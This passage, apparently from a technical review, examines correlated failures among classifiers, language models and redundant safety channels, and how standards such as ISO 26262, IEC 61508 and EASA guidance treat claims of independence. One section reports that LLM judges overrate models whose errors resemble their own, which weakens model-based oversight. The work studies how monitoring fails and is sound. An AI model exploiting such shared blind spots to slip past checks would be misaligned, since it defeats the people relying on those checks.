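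The settings that Toups and colleagues tried can't account for the results of the most accurate services. Those settings can raise the all-fail rate to at most 25 times the product, but the ratios for SHOP, FLUENT and AMNIST are all higher. Matching those ratios requires a much smaller group of much harder inputs, like the 1% of hard images in the pedestrian example.

Disagreement among human annotators predicts only some of the shared failures. Ten people labelled each face in FER+, and the services failed together more often on faces that divided the annotators. But even on faces that the annotators agreed about, the services failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Toups and colleagues also labelled a random sample of the shared failures themselves and had no trouble doing so.

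They repeated the analysis with two well-known neural networks for skin cancer and two dermatologists, who had all classified the same 656 photographs, using biopsies to determine the correct answers. On the 356 photographs that both dermatologists got right, the networks failed together about as often as independent networks would, but on the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, the networks failed together more often. The dermatologists' failures overlapped even more than the networks' did, so using separate human experts doesn't guarantee independence either.

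The overall figures do not show how the results varied with skin colour. The networks' joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above the independent rate on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it on the lightest. A gap in both networks' training data could produce this pattern, but the analysis did not test the cause. Toups and colleagues also could not test whether common data or designs caused the commercial services' failures, because the companies disclose so little about either.

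### Updates mostly fix what competitors already get right

The audit ran from 2020 to 2022, so Toups and colleagues could also see which failures disappeared when a company improved its service. On average, both competitors shared 27% of the failures that an update could have fixed. They shared only 10% of the failures that updates did fix.

Amazon's service for judging reviews is the clearest case. Its error rate on WAIMAI fell by about 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that it and both competitors got wrong did not change. It fixed 78 of these shared errors and made 78 new ones.

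Suppose a service has 1,000 failures, 270 of which are common to all its competitors, and an update fixes 300 of the 1,000. Only 30 of the fixed failures would be common ones if the update followed the proportion that Toups and colleagues found. The service would then have 700 failures, and the common share would have risen from 27% to 34%. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing also raises the share of common failures in programs. Inputs on which every service fails are probably hard, so the next version is likely to fail on them too.

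### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so they allow a far larger comparison. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in total. One leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

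The 33% baseline is too low if models are more likely to choose one wrong option than the others. Jo and colleagues analysed a similar collection of answers and found that most of the excess agreement between models disappeared once they allowed for differences between questions. Even if such options explain the agreement, someone who relies on two models is no safer, because both models will still choose the same wrong answers.

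Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points on Helm, compared with 6.6 points on the other leaderboard. By the same regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their wrong answers about 13.5 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on the other leaderboard.

Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. One may derive from the other, or both from a common base, but a customer could not tell this from the suppliers' names alone.

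Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy and treats different wrong answers as disagreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies as these two would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is zero for independent models and at most 1.

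Error consistency, an older measure, has the same form as CAPA but counts only whether each model is right or wrong. It equals the failure correlation when both models have the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong, and both are wrong on 12% of the set. Their error consistency is 0.5, whether or not their wrong answers match. If each model reports only its chosen option, CAPA is 0.54 when their wrong answers always match and 0.19 when they never do.

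Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend. They also reported that using Mamba, an alternative to the usual network design, might not be enough to make models differ.

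### Failing together and giving the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues' 60% is an average of 1 − d, where d, as before, is the share of joint failures in which the two wrong answers differ. How often two models fail together is a separate quantity, J. A system that raises an alarm whenever two answers differ has an undetected failure rate of

(1 − d) × J.

Suppose two models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Comparing their answers therefore misses errors on 6% of questions. In a second pair, both models are wrong on only 5% of questions but give the same wrong answer in 90% of those cases, so the comparison misses errors on 4.5% of questions. The second pair looks worse on Kim and colleagues' measure but has fewer undetected errors. A pair of more accurate models can likewise be safer even if the models agree more often when both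 are wrong.

When three channels vote by majority, the rate of coincident failure determines how often the vote is right, because two wrong channels prevent a correct majority. Whether their wrong answers match determines only whether the system outputs a wrong answer or finds no majority. In larger groups that output the most common answer, matching also affects accuracy, as it did for Partridge and Yates's letter-reading networks. Pedestrian detectors that output only yes or no have a d of zero, so comparing their answers never reveals a joint failure.

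A model is also worse at checking another model's work when the two make the same errors. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency across companies. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

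### Votes across companies in 2026

Studies from 2026 tested whether a vote among models from different companies beats the best model in the group. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on sets of 1,000 items. In most of the sets, the models decided how two sentences relate, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In another set, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also used RewardBench, with the more recent models GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions.

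| Study and task | Models | Average failure correlation | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 0.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | 3 | 0.56 | 93.3% | about 93% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | – | 84.3% | 90.5% |

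Kohli converted the correlation into an effective number of votes. If n voters have an average failure correlation ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. For nine models and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The figure describes the amount of statistical information in the votes, so it does not mean that two models would vote as accurately as nine.

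All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs have no clear answer, since the people who labeled them often disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

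Kohli estimated that groups of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same tasks. This comparison favours people because Kohli simulated the groups by drawing recorded human answers at random, which cannot reproduce any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items.

In Hossain and colleagues' test, the three models were right on 91% to 93% of the items. If they had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 98%, but it reached only 93.3%. When the correlation between two models' failures is 0.56, each model shares about 60% of its failures with the other. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the vote scored 68% and the average model 71%.

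In the legal test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If fifteen people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. The result therefore doesn't show that the models have a large reserve of unused knowledge, or that a cleverer way of combining their answers could approach 98.4% accuracy.

The vote was still much better than the fifteen models' average of 74.6%, with nearly two-fifths fewer errors. It was less accurate than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the weaker models often outvoted that model by making the same mistake. Manrique and colleagues report that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed.

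All fifteen models failed the same five questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute two of these failures to answer options such as "both" or "none", one to a missing document, one to ambiguous wording and one to a disputed doctrine. A model from a different supplier cannot provide a document missing from the input, just as a second pedestrian detector cannot recover what the camera did not record.

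### Forecasts, estimates and fact-checks

Numerical predictions show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the errors of models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Correlations for the three pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

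These numbers are not comparable with failure correlations between classifiers. An error in the study is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, although neither made a mistake that better training could have prevented. Part of the 0.77 comes from events nobody could have predicted.

Rough numerical estimates avoid that problem because the right answer already exists. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By Kohli's formula, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower. Using different models clearly helped, but errors were not detectably more correlated between models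 of the same family than between other models. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys changed the average error on each question by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main cause of the shared error.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a second company's model as a reviewer. In their system, one model proposed findings for and against a claim, and an auditor model checked each quotation without seeing which side had proposed it. With Alibaba's Qwen in both roles, 79% of the system's verdicts were correct. With Google's Gemma as the auditor, 77% were correct, and the verdicts were no more independent of those of a single Qwen model given the same evidence. The experiment used 300 claims, so it could detect a difference of about six percentage points in correct verdicts but not a smaller one.

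### How much a different company helps

Only comparisons between same-company and cross-company pairs can show how much using separate companies reduces joint failures. In Kohli's main test, the average failure correlation was 0.436 for same-company pairs and 0.389 for cross-company pairs. At the models' average error rate of about 32%, this means roughly 5% fewer joint failures for cross-company pairs. On RewardBench the gap in correlation was 0.109, which would mean about a sixth fewer joint failures for models that are wrong on 8% of items. However, each comparison includes only two same-company pairs, and the three most strongly correlated pairs in the main test were all cross-company. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

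Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from separate development among leading models. On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The pairs from different companies were more accurate on average, which may have offset some benefit.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market suggests that choosing different models matters more than choosing different companies. Each simulated employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants received no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors. The share of applicants with no interview rose somewhat when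 every employer used models from one company, and rose far more when every employer used the same model.

The evidence for mixing models is stronger for AI-written programs. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among several solutions from one model gave 27% of the benefit expected if errors were independent, while using different models raised this to 44%. This comparison does not show whether models from different companies help more than different models from the same company.

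Larger differences between models reduce shared failures. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the correlation between a leading model and a small model with downloadable weights was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes on RewardBench, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-company group without the small models did better, at 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed group did best of all those tested, at 71.3%.

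For a two-channel system, much of this apparent independence comes with a loss of accuracy. The leading models were wrong on 11% of the RewardBench items and the small ones on 34%. These rates and the average correlations imply that two leading models from different companies would fail together on about 5.3% of items, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. Replacing one leading model with a small one therefore reduces joint failures by only about a tenth, while raising disagreements from 11% of items to 35%.

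*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a builder should choose the most accurate models if their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can be worth including because it is right where the others fail. In the paper's example, a mixed group of models averaging 72% accuracy correctly answered a question that a group of mostly GPT models averaging 81% got wrong. This single example doesn't show how often that happens.

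Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of correlated failure than the company name. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' responses became when a program compressed them together, since responses with more patterns in common compress better. They also corrected for simple differences in how often each character appears.

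They then compared the models' answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. They measured shared failure as how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong, corrected for chance. It was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar responses and 0.086 for the least similar. After they adjusted for accuracy, the rank correlation between difference in responses and shared failure averaged −0.15. When they also adjusted for similarity of meaning, it averaged −0.22 and was negative on all ten benchmarks.

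A similar comparison could help a builder shortlist suppliers before paying to label a large test set. The builder would still have to count joint failures on labelled inputs from the intended use, and repeat the count whenever a supplier updates its product.

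## What safety guidance accepts as evidence of separation

A supplier offers a carmaker two pedestrian detectors for one braking system. Separate teams built them from separate data, and the supplier's safety case (the written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) treats them as independent channels. On that basis, the supplier may want to apply less demanding development rules to each channel, or to claim a joint failure rate far below that of either channel alone. An assessor has to decide how far the separation supports either step.

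### Cars and trains

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. A developer can split an ASIL D requirement between two channels developed to the less demanding ASIL B if the channels are sufficiently independent. To show this, the developer has to carry out an analysis of dependent failures, which covers causes that affect both channels and failures that spread from one to the other. The analysis is largely qualitative. Engineers list what the channels share and explain why no item on the list could make both fail. The 2018 edition sets no limit on failure correlation and has no method for comparing two networks' training data.

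Neither ISO/PAS 8800 nor UL 4600 gives automatic credit for separate data or separate teams. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, adds guidance on datasets and on designing systems with AI components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on the safety case and lets the developer choose the architecture.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, set a firmer condition for driverless freight trains. They concluded from the available performance data that a single learned component could not meet the hazard rate for SIL 3, the second-highest of four safety levels. Their design therefore has two channels. It uses the shorter distance estimate and reports a fault if the channels disagree for long. To make the channels independent, they preferred to build one with conventional image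 processing, but they also accepted two differently trained networks. In either case, they called for a statistical test of independence.

A small test set makes such a test easy to pass. Suppose each detector fails on 1% of images and their failures have a correlation of 0.02, which makes them fail together three times as often as independent detectors would. On 10,000 images, the assessor would expect about three joint failures, compared with one if the detectors were independent. Rejecting independence at the usual 5% significance level requires at least four joint failures, so the test would miss the correlation about two times in three. Ruling out much smaller correlations takes almost as much data as testing the whole system directly.

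TIGARS, a British and Japanese research project on autonomous vehicles, produced non-binding recommendations. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggest using different training sets, network designs and development platforms. They also state that independence of failures "should not be assumed" and that developers should consider failure correlation, using experimental data where possible. For organisational diversity, they recommend keeping a network's testers separate from its developers. A single test team separate from both development teams would satisfy this, so meeting the recommendation does not show that the two channels are separate from each other.

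### Aircraft

Aircraft makers need a certification authority's approval, and the European rules for machine learning are still unfinished. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault. It identifies obstacles to certification but sets no requirements, and it describes itself as a snapshot of work in progress.

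The white paper's account of error is still useful for judging a claim of separation. It divides a trained network's error into three parts, which come from the limits of the chosen design, the training sample, and a training procedure that stops short of the best solution. Using different designs can vary the first part between channels, using separate random shards can vary the second, and using different random seeds can vary the third. But all three parts are measured against the network's target, so they don't account for a label fault that both teams share, which makes the target itself wrong.

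For a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency suggested questions to put to applicants (EASA, 2026). They include how the applicant selected and labelled the datasets, how it verified the model, and whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. They do not include how often two networks fail together, and an assessor could ask all of them about each network without learning this.

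EASA also published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA published the second issue of its guidance, a concept paper on AI, in March 2024. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, extends the guidance to operations in which the human user may be absent.

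ED-324 is the document most likely to matter to an applicant. SAE International, a standards body, publishes it as ARP6983, and EUROCAE is the European partner in the project. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the aim is a standard that authorities can recognise as a means of compliance, an accepted way of showing that a product meets the rules. EUROCAE consulted on a draft in summer 2025.

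The publication date has slipped repeatedly. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August 2025, gave a target of June 2026. The annual report gave the third quarter of 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists a draft due on 31 December 2026. Following the draft will not count as formal evidence until authorities recognise a published version. EUROCAE is also preparing separate guidance on common-mode errors, the aviation term for mistakes that can make several channels fail at once.

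### The beta factor

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which ISO 26262 derives, includes a way to put a number on shared failures. In its beta-factor method, an engineer assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both channels, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails at rate p, then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² ≈ βp.

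When failures are rare, β nearly equals the shared-failure fraction. The table shows how β affects two channels that each fail on 1,000 of every million inputs.

| β | Both fail, per million inputs | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 2% | 21 | 48-fold |
| 5% | 51 | 20-fold |
| 10% | 101 | 10-fold |
| 50% | 500 | 2-fold |

The engineer gets β from a scored checklist, which typically gives 1% to 10% for sensors. One of the questions is whether different designers worked on the channels without communicating, so separate teams earn credit. But the checklist is for hardware, and much of it covers things like physical separation, maintenance and protection from heat or moisture. Two networks on separate circuit boards could score well even if both had learned from the same flawed labels.

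A β of a few percent is also far below what experiments with networks have found. Image classifiers trained on separate random samples shared about half of their failures. Suppose a system may fail on at most one image in 100,000. If the supplier assumes a β of 2%, it could allow each channel to fail on one image in 2,000. If β is actually 50%, those channels fail together on one image in 4,000, 25 times the permitted rate.

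Small values of β are more realistic for conventional software than for neural networks. Bloomfield and colleagues report that adding a second, diverse program in software experiments reduced failures by a factor of 10 to 100 on average, which is equivalent to a β between 10% and 1%. An assessor should therefore ask whether the supplier's β came from neural networks or from conventional software.

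Even a measured β can go out of date if the channels are trained further. Suppose two channels each fail on 0.1% of images and share half of those failures, so that both fail on 0.05% and β is 50%. Further training might remove four-fifths of the failures that only one channel makes and none of the shared ones. Each channel would then fail on 0.06% of images, and β would rise to 83%. A supplier who multiplied the new failure rate by the old β would claim a joint rate of 0.03%, when the actual rate was still 0.05%.

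Littlewood and Strigini also warn against dividing the probability of common failure by about ten, which some engineers do on the grounds that two failed channels would probably give different wrong outputs and so reveal the fault. They found no empirical or theoretical justification for doing this with design faults. The reduction is plainly wrong for detectors that only answer yes or no, because two failed channels always give the same wrong answer.

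### Where separation leaks

Littlewood and Strigini wrote their analysis for software that shuts down nuclear reactors. They stress that using separate teams protects a system only if the finished programs fail on different inputs, but a supplier's paperwork mostly documents that the teams were separate.

The table applies their reasoning to the two pedestrian detectors. Each row is something that separate teams with separate images could still share.

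| Shared item | How it could make both detectors fail | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | They describe pedestrians only as people on foot | A review against accident records by people outside both teams |
| Definition of operating conditions | It omits low winter sun, so neither team collects such images | Joint failure rates for each condition found on real roads |
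| Data collection | Both teams use the same camera model, public dataset or pretrained network | The origin of every dataset and pretrained network |
| Annotation guide | Both guides descend from one that omits wheelchair users | Both guides, with their authors and revision histories |
| Tools | One model proposes the boxes for both teams' annotators | A list of shared tools, with independent checks of their output |
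| Reviewers | One expert approves both test plans and overlooks the same case in each | Separate reviewers and separately labelled test images |
| Fixes | Both teams retrain on the same batch of reported failures | A new count of joint failures after every update |

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a fault in a shared computer can affect two programs at the same moment, however different the programs are. Unusually frequent external events can overload the computer whatever program is running, so they are likely to expose the same weakness under both. The same objection applies if a supplier argues that two networks are too different internally for such a fault to affect them together. For the detectors, a crowded crossing could have this effect if dozens of people in view make both networks miss their time limit.

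EASA's conference paper offers a usable test for whether a tool needs formal qualification. The tool may not need it if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unchecked output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that standard, a model that draws bounding boxes for both teams needs close scrutiny unless annotators check every box and look for people the model missed.

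A shared simulator can hide faults too. The TIGARS team tested a self-driving golf cart in simulation and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the detector often misclassified a printed picture of a car as a bed, and the lidar (a laser distance sensor) missed obstacles in the camera's blind spot. After a braking command, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely. None of these problems had appeared in the simulation, so two teams relying on the same simulator would both have missed them.

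Similar working conditions can also lead separate teams to make errors in the same places. Slips such as typing errors are normally random, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that they can cluster if both teams do the same part of the work under time pressure. Two annotation teams that each leave the night images until the last week may both label those images badly, even if the teams have never spoken.

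Copying a fix from one team to the other removes a joint failure if the fix is right and both detectors had the fault. The risk is that the fix is wrong or has side effects. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that recognises attacks in computer traffic, using twice as much training data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it failed on 784 sessions that it had classified correctly before. It made about 1,700 errors in total after retraining, so nearly half of them were new.

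A joint failure count made before an update is weak evidence about the system afterwards. Although the retrained network is better on average, it may now fail on some inputs that the other channel also gets wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a two-channel vehicle, but they saw no evidence to rule it out. If both teams retrain on the same new images, their networks' new failures may also be more likely to coincide.

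### Keeping teams apart or making them differ

A ban on communication stops teams from passing mistakes to each other, but both teams can still make the same mistake independently. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a mistake so natural that 90% of teams would make it. Two separate teams would then both make it 81% of the time. Two teams building pedestrian detectors may well choose the same popular network design and public dataset if nothing requires them to differ.

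A manager can instead require the teams to make different choices. In Littlewood and Miller's model, this replaces one difficulty function with two, which may be high on different inputs. Littlewood and Strigini observe that this requirement also makes the phrase "independent development" misleading. A team that must avoid the other's choices is not statistically independent of it, as it would be if both chose freely, but their products may share fewer failures.

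Such instructions may not change much if the difficulty lies in the problem itself, because different methods will change only how the problem looks. But psychologists have found that presentation alone can alter how hard a task is. For example, noughts and crosses is much easier than a mathematically identical game in which players pick from nine numbers and try to collect three that add up to 15.

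Similarly, one detector team could label pedestrians while the other labels the drivable road surface and treats everything else as an obstacle. The second network could then trigger a stop for a wheelchair user even if no annotator had thought of wheelchairs. It would still have trouble with a dark figure on a dark road, because the figure is hard to see in the image.

Requiring teams to work differently has drawbacks. Whoever writes the instructions for both teams influences both, and more detailed instructions give that person more chances to put the same mistake into each channel. Forcing a team to avoid the best method may also produce a poor network. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini unreservedly recommend different processes only when there is no reason to expect one to be more reliable than the other.

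They also advise removing any weakness in a process that its strengths do not depend on. A team that collects images in Phoenix will have few images of snow, which may be unavoidable if its data is to come from a different source. Careless labelling in Phoenix also makes the channels differ, but it brings no compensating strength, so the supplier should correct it. The benefits of several differences do not necessarily add up. Once two teams' tasks differ enough, requiring a further difference may achieve nothing.

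### One better network instead

The carmaker could also drop the second channel and spend its budget on improving the first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this argument with specifications. If two teams use specifications written in different notations, each specification may be unclear in different places. One team with both specifications could avoid both sets of mistakes, and the finished system would be simpler and cheaper to run. For a pedestrian detector, the single team would have both image collections, both annotation guides and all the reviewers.

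With the figures used earlier, pooling the data reduces misses less than adding a channel does. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images, and doubling its training data lowers this to 0.80% (a scaling exponent of 0.32). If two networks are trained on separate datasets of the original size and share 48% of their failures, they fail together on 0.48% of images. To match that, doubling the data would have to cut the single network's failures by more than half, which requires an exponent of about 1.06. Most of the exponents estimated earlier were around half that or less.

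The comparison changes if the system cannot handle disagreements between the two networks. Exactly one is wrong on a further 1.04% of images, so at least one is wrong on 1.52%, nearly twice the failure rate of the single improved network. If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a person, some of those errors become false alarms.

Littlewood and Strigini give practical objections to the case for a single version. Human mistakes are partly random, so doing a task twice gives some protection even when both teams use the same method. A programmer with two specifications may be overloaded and make more mistakes. Reviewers also sometimes miss errors that they would not have made if they had built the solution themselves, so using the second team's engineers as reviewers wastes some of their value. Two companies with a hundred engineers each may also be harder to merge into one team than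 two programmers.

A compromise is to build both versions but install only one. The developer runs them on the same inputs during testing, investigates every disagreement and corrects the version that will go into service. For neural networks, the inputs could be large amounts of unlabelled driving footage, because only the disagreements need review. However, no second network checks the installed one in situations that the footage did not contain.

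The choice therefore depends partly on what the vehicle can do when its channels disagree. Gleirscher and colleagues' voter can act on the shorter distance because stopping a freight train is usually safe. A vehicle that must keep moving needs a third channel, or a good reason to trust one channel over the other. The designers of the TIGARS golf cart trusted the lidar's distance measurements and used the stereo camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the benefit of having two different channels.
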